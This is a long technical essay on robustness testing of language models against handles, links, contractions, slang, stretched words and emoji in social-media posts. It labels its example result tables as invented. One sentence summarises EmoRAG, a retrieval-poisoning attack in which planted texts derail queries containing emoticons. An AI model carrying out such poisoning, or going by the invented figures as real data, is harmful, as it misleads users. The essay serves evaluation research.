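Extra text can lower a model's score by almost nothing or by half, depending on the task. The large drops are probably because a model can take its answer from a distracting sentence instead of the rest of the passage. A random handle contains nothing that resembles an answer, so its effect on a sentiment task is probably closer to the small drops at the top of the table than to the large ones at the bottom. But a summary may take up only a small part of a long film review, whereas a link can make up a third of a short tweet. The table also gives only net changes in accuracy, so many individual answers may have changed even where accuracy barely did.

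Later models also seemed to handle the altered film reviews better. Without worked examples in the prompt, adding the summary about a person lowered accuracy by 23.9 points for text-davinci-001, 4.3 points for text-davinci-002 and 2.0 points for text-davinci-003. The first figure is uncertain because Chen and colleagues averaged three prompts, and the accuracy of text-davinci-001 on the altered reviews varied among them with a standard deviation of 18.6 points. OpenAI has long since replaced all three models. Extrapolating from them to the models of 2026 would be guesswork, so a tester who wants to know how a random handle affects a current model has to add one and count the changed answers.

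### A design with six conditions

Repeating CheckList's test on a chat model would leave several possible explanations for any changed answers. CheckList reports one rate for handles and links combined, so readers can't tell which of the two changed the answers. Either might also have changed them by making the tweet longer. Some changes could also come from a chat model's ordinary run-to-run variation. BERT and RoBERTa don't vary this way in normal use, because a classifier with fixed weights gives the same text the same label every time.

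Six conditions can separate these explanations. The tester runs every post clean, clean again, with neutral filler, with a handle, with a link, and with both a handle and a link. Under GPT-2's rules, the random handle from CheckList takes up at least four tokens and the link at least nine, so no single piece of filler can match the length of both. The tester can instead give all four altered versions the same total length. If the handle and the link have exactly four and nine tokens, the handle version gets nine tokens of filler, the link version gets four, and the filler version gets thirteen. The tester should count tokens with the tokenizer of the model under test, where one is available, because counts differ between tokenizers.

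The results below are invented. They show what testing a chat model on 1,000 posts might produce, with each condition compared with the first clean run.

| Condition | Added to the post | Changed labels | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | nothing | – | – |
| Clean, repeated | nothing | 30 | 3.0% |
| Filler | 13 tokens of filler | 50 | 5.0% |
| Handle | handle and 9 tokens of filler | 55 | 5.5% |
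| Link | link and 4 tokens of filler | 90 | 9.0% |
| Both | handle and link | 94 | 9.4% |

A tester who ran only the first and last conditions would report a flip rate of 9.4% for "handles and links". Running all six lets the tester break that figure down. About 3 points are run-to-run variation, and thirteen tokens of neutral text add another 2. Replacing part of that text with a link adds 4 points, while a handle adds only half a point. Together these effects predict a flip rate of $5.0 + 0.5 + 4.0 = 9.5\%$, close to the observed 9.4%, so there is no sign that handles and links are worse in combination.

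These subtractions are approximate because a post close to the boundary between two labels might change label due to random variation, filler or a link, yet it counts only once in each row. The differences are still more informative than the raw rates if they are larger than chance would produce.

McNemar's test can check this, now applied to changed labels instead of correct answers. Suppose 30 posts changed label in both the link and the filler conditions. Then 60 changed only with the link and 20 only with the filler, and the statistic is $(60-20)^2/(60+20) = 20$, well above the threshold of 3.84. For the handle, suppose 35 posts changed in both conditions, so 20 changed only with the handle and 15 only with the filler. The statistic is $(20-15)^2/(20+15) \approx 0.7$. The half-point difference between the handle and the filler could easily be chance, and if the same proportions held,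 the tester would need about 5,400 posts to reach the threshold.

Small tests cannot detect effects of this size. *FLUKE* (2025), a robustness framework with results for models up to GPT-5, lists length as a separate modification. For GPT-4o, it reports a rate of 3.0% on that modification, with an interval from 1.0% to 8.5%, the width to expect from about 100 texts. In the invented results, an interval that wide would cover the repeated clean run, the filler and the handle.

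The choice of filler can also mislead, because a phrase that happens to change many labels could make a link look safe by comparison. In CheckList's results, replacing one neutral word with another changed between 9.4% and 16.2% of the systems' answers. A tester should therefore write several fillers, such as "sent from my phone on a Tuesday afternoon", and check that they produce similar flip rates. Each post should also get a new random handle and link. A tester who tries several on each post should report the average flip rate, not the share of posts on which any of them changed the label.

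The instructions to the model must stay the same in all six conditions, because changing the prompt's wording can shift results more than adding a handle is likely to. In Chen and colleagues' reading-comprehension test, text-davinci-003 averaged 66.8 on unaltered text over three prompts without worked examples, with a standard deviation of 9.8. Repeating all six conditions with several prompts would show whether the effect of a link depends on the prompt's wording.

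A chat model may also give an answer outside the allowed labels. Chen and colleagues asked text-davinci-003 to label film reviews "positive" or "negative", and it often replied "neutral". If the tester discards such replies, the results will miss cases where adding a link changes the answer from "negative" to "neutral". The flip rate will include these cases if the tester decides before the first run to count "neutral" as a separate label.

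## How models read handles and links

CheckList's test treats a random handle or link as irrelevant to a tweet's sentiment. Naseem, Razzak and colleagues (2020), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Word Representation Models*, went further and described handles, links and hashtags in general as useful to people but uninformative to machines. They wrote that researchers usually replaced links with a tag and deleted handles. *Comparative sentiment analysis of public perception* (2025), which covers monkeypox and COVID-19, still deletes both from its tweets, on the grounds that links reveal little about sentiment. Its procedure first expands Twitter's short links into full addresses, which recovers the name of the site, and then deletes those addresses.

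A language model has no built-in rule for skipping a handle. It converts every token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and calculates its answer from all the embeddings. During training, the model may learn to give handles little weight, or it may learn that one particular handle usually appears in hostile posts. The survey by Naseem and colleagues includes evidence against deletion. It cites a study of tweets by Bao and colleagues in which keeping link features improved a simple classifier's results. It also summarises a comparison of six cleaning steps in which removing links, stop words and special characters made sentiment classification worse.

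### Placeholders

Replacing a handle with a placeholder preserves the fact that the writer mentioned somebody, but not whom. Nguyen, Vu and Nguyen (2020) trained *BERTweet* on 850 million English tweets after converting every handle to @USER and every link to HTTPURL. Barbieri, Camacho-Collados and colleagues (2020) built *TweetEval*, a benchmark of seven tweet-classification tasks, and anonymised the handles and removed the links. The instructions for one of their models, Cardiff NLP's *Twitter-roBERTa-base*, use "@user" for handles and "http" for links. *InfoMiner at WNUT-2020 Task 2* (2020) describes a system for finding informative tweets about COVID-19. One of the models in that system, CT-BERT, uses "twitteruser" and "twitterurl".

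The airline complaint from the first section therefore has three versions, even before any other cleaning:

| Model | Text after replacing the handle and link |
|---|---|
| BERTweet | @USER They dont care and the wait was soooo long!!! HTTPURL #TravelFail |
| Twitter-roBERTa-base | @user They dont care and the wait was soooo long!!! http #TravelFail |
| CT-BERT | twitteruser They dont care and the wait was soooo long!!! twitterurl #TravelFail |

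Replacing handles with placeholders makes some invariance tests meaningless. If a program turns both "@JetBlue" and "@pi9QDK" into "@user", swapping one for the other doesn't change the model's input, so the flip rate is zero for any classifier with fixed weights, however it would have reacted to the original handles. Adding a handle still changes the input, but adding ten different random handles one at a time produces the same input each time, because each becomes "@user". Testers should therefore record whether they perturbed the text before or after the handles were replaced.

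The replacement step can also miss handles. Cardiff NLP's short program splits text at spaces and replaces any piece that begins with @ or http. It leaves "(@JetBlue)" and ".@JetBlue" unchanged because another character comes before the @. It also misses handles that follow a line break without a space, and web addresses that begin with "www". It turns "@JetBlue's crew" into "@user crew", which loses the possessive. A stress test that puts handles in brackets or after a full stop would therefore send raw handles to a model whose training text mostly had placeholders.

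The effect of a raw handle on such a model depends on its training. BERTweet's vocabulary of 64,000 tokens comes from tweets in which handles had already been replaced, so a raw "@JetBlue" will probably be split into pieces that rarely followed an @ in its training data. Conversely, a model trained on raw text will process "@USER" as an ordinary handle and "HTTPURL" as an odd word in capitals. It may infer what they stand for, but it was not trained to treat them as placeholders for all handles and links.

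The published results for BERTweet give only a rough idea of how much unfamiliar placeholders lower a model's scores. Nguyen and colleagues put the placeholders into the test data for all their models, including RoBERTa, which had learned from ordinary text. After further training on each task, BERTweet scored 73.2 on sentiment and 74.6 on irony, while the RoBERTa model of the same size scored 71.6 and 71.0. Familiarity with the placeholders may explain part of these gaps, but BERTweet had also seen far more tweets. RoBERTa could also learn the placeholders from the task's training data, which a chat model given only a single post and an instruction cannot do.

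A model's official placeholder may rarely have appeared in its training data. Barbieri and colleagues left tweets with links out of the 60 million they used for further training, to avoid bots and spam. A bare "http" at the end of a tweet can therefore hardly have appeared in that training, although users of the model are instructed to insert it. A tester can check whether this matters by running the same posts with the raw link, with "http" and with no link, then comparing the labels.

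### Masking names in hate-speech data

*Predictive Embeddings for Hate Speech Detection on Twitter* (Kshirsagar, Cukuvac and colleagues, 2018) compared four versions of the same tweets, using a small neural network classifier that combined the embeddings of each tweet's words. Two versions kept the names, and two replaced user names with "USER" and other named entities with "ENT". One version in each pair was converted to lower case. The table gives the average validation loss, which measures how far the predicted probabilities are from the correct labels on tweets held back from training, so lower is better.

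| | Original capitals | Lower case |
|---|---|---|
| Names kept | 0.32 | 0.40 |
| Names replaced | 0.46 | 0.47 |

Replacing the names raised the loss by 0.14 with the original capitals and by 0.07 in lower case. The smaller figure is probably fairer, because the version with the original capitals seems to have lost some of them. In the paper's example of that version, "Now" has become "now" and "XX" has become "xx". This would also explain why converting it to lower case made almost no further difference.

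The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of handles, because the replacement also covered other names. In the printed example, it turned "RT", which marks a retweet, into "ENT". One of the datasets contains many tweets about contestants on the television show *My Kitchen Rules*, and the model grouped "katieandnikki" with sexist insults and hashtags. Some of the increase in loss may come from hiding contestants' names rather than users' handles.

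The model may also have reached a lower loss with names without understanding the tweets better. Kshirsagar and colleagues found harmless tweets that the model had labelled hateful, and suspected it was "learning user names instead of semantic content". In one, a retweet, somebody says they don't know what something is and asks whether it was supposed to be funny. The tweet names two accounts, and the rest of it doesn't look hateful.

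The way researchers collected and divided the data made this shortcut more likely to work. *You Are What You Tweet* (2020) re-examined the dataset with the cooking-show tweets and could still retrieve about 10,000 tweets, from 1,458 users. Only 443 users had posted any of the hateful tweets, and some had posted a great many. When researchers divide such a collection tweet by tweet, the same author often ends up in both the training and the test data. Retweets put the original author's handle into the text, and people who post a lot tend to reply to the same accounts. A classifier can therefore score well by recognising a particular group of users, then fail on tweets from a new group.

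One solution is to put all of a user's tweets in either the training data or the test data. If masking handles still raised the loss, the model would be using them for something more general than remembering particular authors. Masking handles, links and other names in separate runs would also help, since masking them all at once can't show which of them mattered.

Results for stance detection, the task of telling whether a writer supports or opposes something, also depend on what counts as a feature. *Stance Detection on Tweets* (2018) tested support vector machines, an older kind of classifier, on Turkish tweets. Adding hashtags to the tweet's words improved the results, but adding features based on links did not improve them further. *Your Stance is Exposed!* (2019) used English tweets and predicted a user's stance from the accounts the user had mentioned and the web domains in the user's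 tweets and likes. One link may add little to the words of a single tweet, but a year of links to the same campaign site could reveal a good deal about the person who posted them.

### User names that became single tokens

A tokenizer splits a random handle such as "@pi9QDK" into short pieces, most of which appear many times elsewhere in a model's training text. A few real user names became single tokens because they occurred often in the sample used to build the tokenizer, but they hardly appeared in the model's training text. The best-known is " SolidGoldMagikarp", usually traced to a Reddit user. The token " davidjl", which GPT-4 garbled in Willison's example, looks like a similar case.

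This can happen because developers often build the tokenizer before training the model, using a smaller and different collection of text. Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, call the resulting tokens under-trained. Merging can also leave fragments behind. To build the token " TheNitromeFan", GPT-2's tokenizer first had to build " TheNitrome". The shorter token stays in the vocabulary, but the tokenizer uses the longer one whenever the full name occurs, so the model has almost no examples of the fragment to learn from. Very little text is needed to create an under-trained token. Land and Bartolo traced several in the tokenizer of StarCoder2, a model for programming, to one document.

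One method for finding under-trained tokens is to check the model's embeddings. Most models have one table of embeddings for reading tokens and another for choosing the next token. If a token never appears in the training text, its input embedding gets no useful updates. It stays near its small starting value, or shrinks towards zero if the training procedure gradually reduces unused weights. A very short input embedding therefore suggests that the token is under-trained.

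Some models use one table for both purposes, and for these the method relies on what happens at the output. At every training step, the model lowers the scores of tokens that were not the correct next one. Tokens that are never correct all get similar updates, so their embeddings drift in a similar direction. Land and Bartolo take a set $R$ of tokens known to be unused, such as spare entries in the vocabulary, and average their embeddings $e_i$. They then measure how far the embedding of each other token $j$ points away from that average:

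$$\bar{u} = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{i \in R} e_i, \qquad d_j = 1 - \frac{e_j \cdot \bar{u}}{\lVert e_j \rVert \, \lVert \bar{u} \rVert}$$

A value of $d_j$ near zero means that the token's embedding points in nearly the same direction as those of the unused tokens. The method ranks the vocabulary by the chosen measure and selects the most suspicious 2%. It then tests each selected token with repetitive prompts that would make the model repeat a normal token with high probability. If the model gives the suspect token a probability below 1% on every prompt, the method counts it as confirmed.

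To check the 2% cut-off, Land and Bartolo also tested almost the whole vocabulary of OLMo v1.7, a model with public training data. Of 49,575 tokens, 191 met the criterion, and 175 of those were among the 993 most suspicious. The shortcut thus found about 92% of them with a fiftieth of the work. Here are some of their counts for other models, which include fragments of program code and foreign words as well as user names:

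| Model | Source of its tokenizer | Confirmed, of those tested | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | built for GPT-2 | 67 of 999 | " RandomRedditor" |
| GPT-J 6B | taken from GPT-2 | 200 of 999 | " SolidGoldMagikarp" |
| Phi-2 | taken from GPT-2 | 103 of 999 | " TheNitrome" |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | built from the model's own training data | 10 of 993 | "FFIRMED" |
| Llama 3 8B | extended from GPT-4's | 556 of 2,540 | " ForCanBeConverted" |

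The user name " SolidGoldMagikarp" was a confirmed under-trained token in GPT-J and Phi-2 but not in GPT-2, although all three use the same tokenizer. GPT-J and Phi-2 were trained on data less similar to the tokenizer's training data than GPT-2's was. The same user name can therefore cause trouble in one model but not in another. GPT-NeoX, whose tokenizer and model were trained on the same dataset, had very few under-trained tokens of any kind.

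Testers can't inspect a model this way when its weights are private, but they can ask it to repeat a suspect string. Using such prompts, Land and Bartolo found that OpenAI's models before GPT-4o failed on many under-trained tokens. Some models produced a different string and then could not tell it from the original, and others fell into repetition. GPT-4o had a new tokenizer and a new set of problem tokens, including some that apparently came from Chinese advertisements. *AnomaLLMy* (2024) describes another method for closed models, based on finding single-token predictions made with low confidence. These findings date from 2024, and a new tokenizer can remove old problem tokens or create new ones.

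CheckList's random handles are unlikely to trigger this fault, and putting an @ in front of a known problem name may not trigger it either. The token " SolidGoldMagikarp" begins with a space, but "@SolidGoldMagikarp" has no space before the name, so GPT-2's tokenizer has to split the name differently. A tester looking for under-trained names should take them from a list made for the model being tested and try each one with and without the @.

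### Handles as clues to identity

Many handles identify a particular person or organisation. *Bidirectional Recurrent Models for Offensive Tweet Classification* (2019) gives the example "Hey @LIRR, you are disgusting." The handle belongs to the Long Island Rail Road, so the insult targets an organisation. The task included classifying the type of target, but the organisers had replaced the handles in the training data with @USER. A classifier can still label the altered sentence offensive, but the text no longer shows whether the target is an organisation or a private individual.

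*TimeLMs* (2022), a series of language models trained on tweets from successive periods, replaces handles with "@user" except those of verified users, who at the time were mostly public figures, companies and institutions. Such a model can learn what people usually write to an airline or a politician. Adding "@JetBlue" to a test post is therefore a different perturbation from adding "@pi9QDK". The model may associate the first with complaints about delays, while the second reaches it as "@user".

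The accounts that people mention can also be evidence about the writer. In *Analyzing Gender Polarity in Short Social Media Texts with BERT*, Yousefian Jazi (2024) trained BERT-based models to predict the gender of a Twitter account's owner. Mentions of other accounts, together with emoji and emoticons, affected how well the models did this. The proposed use is in security, since a post that doesn't fit the owner's usual style might mean that somebody else has taken over the account. The same signal could affect tasks where the writer's gender should be irrelevant.

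That study tested gender prediction, so it doesn't show that a handle changes a model's answer about something else. A handle could plausibly do so, at least in older systems, because replacing one person's name with another changed some sentiment labels in CheckList's tests, and many handles contain a first name or surname. To test a current model, one can attach "@emily_4821" and "@mohammed_4821" to the same posts and have the model label each post as abusive or not. If it labels 60 posts abusive only with the first handle and 58 only with the second, its labels are unstable but don't clearly favor either name. If the counts are 100 and 18, it is treating the names differently. The flip rate is the same in both cases, so the tester also has to report the direction of the changes.

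### Links as clues to a source

A full web address often names the site and includes several words about the page. Experiments with metadata conditioning show that language models can learn a lot from this. In this method, researchers put information about a document, such as its web address, before the text during pretraining, the first and longest stage of training. If a news site's address comes before each of its articles, the model can learn what text from that site usually looks like.

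*Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) describes a method called *MeCo*, short for metadata conditioning then cooldown. It adds web addresses to the training text for most of pretraining and drops them at the end, so that the finished model also works without them. This made pretraining up to 33% faster. Adding suitable metadata to the finished model's prompt also improved its performance on some tasks and reduced harmful output. A web address in the prompt can therefore influence how such a model answers, even though the address contains no instructions.

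*URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) compared web addresses with a score for the text's educational quality and with labels for its topic and format. Only the addresses sped up training. With five worked examples in the prompt, a model trained with addresses on 60 billion tokens matched the average score across nine tasks of an ordinary model trained on 100 billion. The addresses evidently provided useful information that the quality score and labels did not.

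Training with metadata may make models worse at handling short texts. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) used artificial languages generated by fixed rules, so the hidden category behind each text was known. Models trained with metadata were worse than ordinary models at working out that category from a short prompt, but did about as well with a longer one. Tweets are short, so if the result carries over to real language, a model trained this way might depend more on a link when the rest of the post offers few clues. Whether it does carry over would need to be tested on actual posts.

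In these experiments, the address in front of a training document identifies that document's source, whereas a link in a tweet points to a different page. *MeCo* also does not study how its method interacts with post-training, the later stage that turns a pretrained model into a chat assistant. The results do establish that a web address can be informative to a model, contrary to the older view that it never is.

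Twitter's short links are much less informative than full addresses. *BERTuit* (2022), which presents a model for Spanish tweets, excluded tweets that contained only a link because shortening strips the address of any possible meaning. The shortened links all begin with "https://t.co/", whether they lead to a newspaper or a scam. CheckList's random short links therefore test how a model reacts to the presence of a link, not to its source. TextFlint's example link is more informative because it contains "github" and the toolkit's name.

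### Choosing handles and links for a test

Whether a handle or link is noise depends on the model's task. Barbieri and colleagues excluded tweets with links because spam and bot accounts often use them, so a spam filter that changes its answer when even a random short link is added may be working as intended.

| Change to the post | Question for the model | Must the answer stay the same? |
|---|---|---|
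| Add @pi9QDK | Is the post positive or negative? | yes |
| Replace @LIRR with @pi9QDK | Does the insult target an organisation? | no |
| Add a random short link | Is the post positive or negative? | yes |
| Add a random short link | Is the post spam? | no |
| Add a link to a party's campaign site | Which party does the writer support? | no |
| Add a link to a health agency's site | Is the claim in the post true? | no |

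An invariance test suits only the rows marked "yes". For the others, a tester has to decide which changes in the model's output would be reasonable. The last row is the hardest. A link to a health agency is some evidence for a medical claim, but anyone can type a plausible address, and a model without web access can't check that the page exists or supports the claim.

A tester can measure how much a model relies on a link's address by showing it true and false medical claims, each in four versions: with no link, with a random short link, with an invented address on a health agency's site, and with an invented address on a joke site. If the random link raises the share of claims that the model accepts, the presence of a link is enough to affect its answers. If the agency's address raises it further, the model is also responding to the named source. The false claims matter most, because a model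 that accepts many more of them with the agency's address attached can be misled by anyone who makes up a link.

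## Contractions, slang, stretched words and emoji

Contractions, slang and stretched words change the wording of a sentence, and an emoji can change its tone. A tester can add a handle or a link to a post without changing the sentence. The table gives a rule for each pattern and a case where the rule fails.

| Pattern | Input | Output | Where the rule fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contracting | They do not care | They don't care | "He has two bags" becomes "He's two bags" |
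| Expanding | He's late | He is late | "He's lost his bag" becomes "He is lost his bag" |
| Dropping the apostrophe | They don't care | They dont care | "We're" becomes "were", a different word |
| Slang substitution | See you there | See u there | "young" becomes "ung" if the rule also matches parts of words |
| Inserted filler | The flight is late | The flight is late lol | the writer now sounds amused |
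| Stretching | so long | sooo long | "lose" with one extra "o" becomes "loose" |
| Inserted emoji | Great service | Great service 🙄 | praise becomes sarcasm |
| Emoticon to emoji | Thanks :) | Thanks 🙂 | the ":/" in "https://" becomes an unhappy face |

### Contractions with an apostrophe

TextFlint's Contraction transformation replaces phrases such as "will not" and "he has" with "won't" and "he's". Gui and colleagues argue that this changes neither syntax nor meaning, so it suits every language task, including those that label each word. That is true of most sentences, but "he has" normally contracts only when "has" is an auxiliary verb, as in "he has left". In tasks that label each word, the correct labels may also need to change, because "will not" has two labels and some datasets treat "won't" as one word.

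The paper's result tables have no row for English contractions. The SwapContraction row is for Chinese word segmentation, the task of dividing unspaced text into words, where the transformation lowered the average score of eight models from 92.26 to 86.43. Dynaboard's single robustness score doesn't isolate the effect of the English contraction rule either. Both suites date from 2021, so even separate figures for contractions would describe models that are long out of date.

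Expanding a contraction is harder than forming one, because "he's" can stand for "he is" or "he has", and "he'd" for "he had" or "he would". *The Sensitivity of Word Embeddings-based Author Detection Models to Semantic-preserving Adversarial Perturbations* (2021) describes a test that expanded every contraction in crime fiction by Agatha Christie. The same step also replaced every "I" with "myself", producing "myself can tell you", so the effects of the two edits can't be separated. The task was to identify the author, and contractions are fair evidence of who wrote a text, so a changed answer would not necessarily be a mistake.

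Tran points out that contracted and expanded forms occur at different rates in training text, so a model may continue them differently. If "do not" is more common in manuals and "don't" in conversation, a model could learn to expect different kinds of text after each. Even frequent exposure to both forms therefore doesn't guarantee the same answer to both. It is plausible that models have read "don't" often enough for the contraction to be ignored, but less so for rarer forms such as "mustn't" and "it'd". A result for "don't" may therefore not apply to them.

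### Contractions without an apostrophe

The argument from frequency is much weaker once the apostrophe is gone. "Dont" and "didnt" are recognisable misspellings that will have appeared in a model's web training data. But "we'll" becomes "well", "she'll" becomes "shell" and "we're" becomes "were". "Well" is very common in training data, but nearly always as a different word, so a model's familiarity with the string could lead to a misreading.

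Dropping the apostrophe from a possessive can remove information. "The passenger's bags" and "the passengers' bags" both become "the passengers bags", so a reader can't tell from the phrase whether there was one passenger or several. Tran's rule drops apostrophes from both possessives and contractions, and Tran notes that "it's" can become confused with "its". A tester should therefore separate three groups: contractions like "dont", contractions that match another word, like "its", and possessives.

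Tran gives no accuracy figure for dropped apostrophes. The nearest measurement is the confusable-words test, whose word list includes "its" and "it's". But the result also covers pairs such as "their" and "there", so it doesn't isolate the effect of a missing apostrophe.

The apostrophe itself comes in a straight and a curly form. Phones and word processors often insert the curly one, while a programmer's test file usually has the straight one. GPT-2's pre-tokenizer treats only the straight one as part of a contraction:

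| Form | Pieces before merging |
|---|---|
| do not | `do\| not` |
| don't, straight | `don\|'t` |
| don’t, curly | `don\|’\|t` |
| dont | `dont` |

Running the same posts with "do not", "don't", "dont" and the curly-apostrophe "don’t" would test the claim that contractions are harmless. If switching from "do not" to "don't" changes no more answers than running the same text twice, the contraction is harmless for that model and task. That result would not carry over to "dont" or the curly form.

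### Slang and inserted fillers

Slang substitution uses a list of replacements, such as "u" for "you", "ppl" for "people" and "2" for "to". The list should match only whole words. It also needs regular updating, because a list from 2015 would now test a model partly on expressions that few people use. A rule can't replace the list very well. One of Tran's perturbations drops vowels and turns "hello" into "hll", which resembles "ppl", but people actually write only the second. A model that fails on "hll" may therefore have no trouble with "ppl".

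Inserting a filler such as "lol" is simpler, because it leaves the original words unchanged. The closest evidence comes from *Prompt PerturbAItions*, in which Shimgekar, Goyal and colleagues (2026) appended one word to each of 900 questions from three benchmarks, covering school science, arithmetic word problems and academic subjects. The word was polite ("please"), random ("banana"), mildly negative ("silly", "lame") or more strongly abusive. The table gives each model's accuracy without the extra word and the change in percentage points with three of these kinds of word.

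| Model | No added word | Polite | Mildly negative | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 64.7 | −1.4 | −1.8 | −4.4 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 59.1 | +0.9 | +0.5 | −13.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 33.9 | −1.6 | −4.1 | −3.5 |
| LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct | 28.7 | −4.1 | −0.9 | −3.6 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 26.0 | −1.2 | −1.6 | −6.5 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 24.4 | −4.6 | −8.5 | −8.7 |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 11.1 | +0.7 | +0.4 | −1.1 |

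A random word harmed six of the seven models more than a polite one did. "Lol" is probably closer to "please" than to "banana", since people do end messages with it, but this is a guess because none of the example words is internet slang.

The test setup also overstates the problem for chatbot users. Shimgekar and colleagues limited each answer to one token, so the models could not work through the arithmetic or point out that "banana" looked out of place. When the models could answer freely, the effects were smaller and mostly not statistically significant. The 13-point drop for Gemini-2.5-Flash is therefore a poor estimate of how one stray word would affect an ordinary conversation, even with that model.

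### Stretched words

A rule for stretching words has to specify which word to stretch, which letter to repeat and how many times. Adding a single letter can produce a different word, such as "loose" from "lose" or "too" from "to". English words almost never contain the same letter three times in a row, so a run of three or more avoids this problem and looks more like deliberate emphasis.

Tran reports a drop of 1.88 percentage points for stretched words, a net loss of about 22 of the 1,172 science questions. This may overstate the effect of "soooo" in a real post, because Tran's rule can stretch small words such as "is" and "a", which writers seldom emphasise this way. Some of the loss may also come from repeated question marks rather than stretched words. A tester could separate the two effects by running the same questions with only the words stretched and then with only the punctuation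 repeated.

### Inserted emoji and exchanged emoticons

An emoji looks like one character but takes up several bytes in UTF-8, the standard encoding for text on the web. A simple smiling face takes four bytes, which a byte-pair tokenizer may or may not merge into a single token. Some emoji are sequences of several characters. The family of two adults and a child consists of three emoji and two invisible joining characters, 18 bytes in all. A perturbation that inserts a space in the middle of the sequence splits it into separate emoji.

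Replacing an emoticon with its matching emoji, such as ":)" with 🙂, should preserve more of the meaning than adding a new emoji. The replacement rule needs care because emoticons are made of ordinary characters. A rule that replaces every match would break links that begin with "https://", which contains ":/", and would turn the "<3" in "x <3" into a heart.

Tran's judge gave the family of perturbations that includes this exchange a same-meaning rate of 1.00. This is weak evidence about emoticons, because none of the four source texts Tran shows contains an emoticon for the rule to convert.

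Emoticons can also affect software that searches a collection of documents before a model answers. *EmoRAG* (2025) describes an attack in which five texts planted in a database of millions of entries made queries containing emoticons go wrong almost every time. The result doesn't show how often emoticons would mislead a search without planted texts.

### Emoji, slang and repetition in quantized models

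Quantization saves memory by storing each of a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, with fewer bits. A weight stored in 16 bits can take 65,536 values, while one stored in 4 bits can take only 16. Many people who run a model on their own computer use a quantized version, so it matters whether the lost precision makes the model more sensitive to noise.

The broadest test of this is by Ayadi, Daróczi and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability Scaling Laws for Quantized Large Language Models*. Their main experiments used four LLaMA models from Meta, released in 2024, with 1, 3, 8 and 70 billion weights. They compared the 16-bit originals with versions at 8, 4, 3 and 2 bits, made by several compression methods. With 63 versions of the models, three sets of questions, and 15 perturbations at two intensities plus a clean run, they carried out

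$$63 \times 3 \times (1 + 15 \times 2) = 5{,}859$$

experiments, each on 1,000 questions. They also tested models from the OPT and Qwen3 families.

Three of the patterns are relevant here:

- Emoji inserts characters from a list of 115 at random places. Ayadi and colleagues call this a new type of perturbation, although NL-Augmenter had emoji transformations in 2021.
- Slang inserts terms such as "lol", "rofl" and "imo" at random places and leaves the original words alone, so it tests fillers and not substitutions like "u".
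- Repetition doubles random letters ("Whatt is the capital of France?") or whole words ("What What is the capital of France?"). The rule draws on Moradi and Samwald (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Language Models to Input Perturbations*, and neither version imitates "soooo".

The intensity, either 4 or 16, sets the number of changes. For word-level edits, it can't exceed the number of words in the prompt. At intensity 4, the slang rule could produce "What lol is the imo capital rofl of lol France?", which is already noisier than most real messages. The table gives the 16-bit models' percentage accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions. The perturbed figures are averages over all 15 perturbations, with the standard deviation after the ± sign.

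| Model | Clean | Intensity 4 | Intensity 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 33.8 | 19.2 ± 5.0 | 7.8 ± 7.7 |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 54.9 | 38.4 ± 6.4 | 18.9 ± 12.6 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 69.1 | 51.9 ± 6.9 | 28.3 ± 15.6 |
| LLaMA-3-70B | 72.8 | 70.6 ± 3.7 | 50.3 ± 14.5 |

At intensity 4, the largest model lost about 2 points and the other three lost between 14 and 18. At intensity 16, even the largest lost more than 22.

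None of these figures is a result for emoji or slang. The 15 perturbations also include deleted letters, words translated into other languages, and leetspeak, which replaces letters with lookalikes such as "3" for "E". Ayadi and colleagues show the separate results for LLaMA-3-8B and five 4-bit versions of it as radar charts, without printing the values. The averages put only loose limits on any one pattern. If the standard deviation $s$ describes the spread across the 15 perturbations, then the accuracy $a_j$ under perturbation $j$ must satisfy

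$$|a_j - \bar{a}| \le s\sqrt{15-1}$$

where $\bar{a}$ is the average. For LLaMA-3-70B at intensity 4, the limit is about 14 points on either side of 70.6. Emoji alone could therefore have cost this model as much as 16 points compared with clean questions, or nothing at all.

Quantizing LLaMA-3-8B to 4-bit weights did not noticeably lower its accuracy under the perturbations. Ayadi and colleagues also compared models by total size, the number of weights multiplied by the bits per weight. By this measure, a model with 16 billion weights at 4 bits is as large as one with 4 billion at 16 bits. For a given total size, 4-bit models had the highest accuracy on perturbed questions. The researchers attribute this to 4-bit models' predictions staying close to the original's, while the saved memory leaves room for more weights. At 2 bits, the predictions differed much more from the original's.

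Their claim that quantization "enhances" robustness is mostly about uncertainty. They checked whether a model's token probabilities were more spread out when its answer was wrong. Their score is the chance that a random wrong answer shows more uncertainty than a random right one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. For the 16-bit LLaMA-3-8B, the score fell from 0.715 on clean questions to 0.640 at intensity 16. Several 4-bit versions scored higher than the 16-bit model under perturbation. A higher score helps a system that passes uncertain answers to a person, but it doesn't mean the 4-bit models got more questions right.

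### When a changed answer is correct

General-knowledge questions make such results easy to interpret, because adding "rofl" to a question about France's capital doesn't change the answer. In sentiment analysis, an emoji can change the correct label. "Great, another delay" may leave some doubt about the writer's mood, but "Great, another delay 🙃" is almost certainly sarcastic. A model that changes its label from positive to negative when the emoji is added has interpreted it correctly, but an invariance test would count the change as a failure. Ayadi and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Hand and others, which found that emoji and text together shape how readers perceive a message and its sender.

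Stretching a word can also change a text's sentiment. "Sooo helpful" can be warm or sarcastic, and "the wait was sooo long" is a stronger complaint than "the wait was so long". A directional test can handle the stronger complaint but not the possible sarcasm. A smiling-face emoji usually makes a text more positive, but after "thanks for losing my bag" it may do the opposite.

One solution is to have people label both versions. Separate groups should read the original and the altered posts, so that nobody is influenced by having seen the other version. Suppose a tester adds an emoji to 1,000 posts and gets these invented results:

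| | People's label changed | People's label stayed the same |
|---|---|---|
| Model's label changed | 50 | 30 |
| Model's label stayed the same | 20 | 900 |

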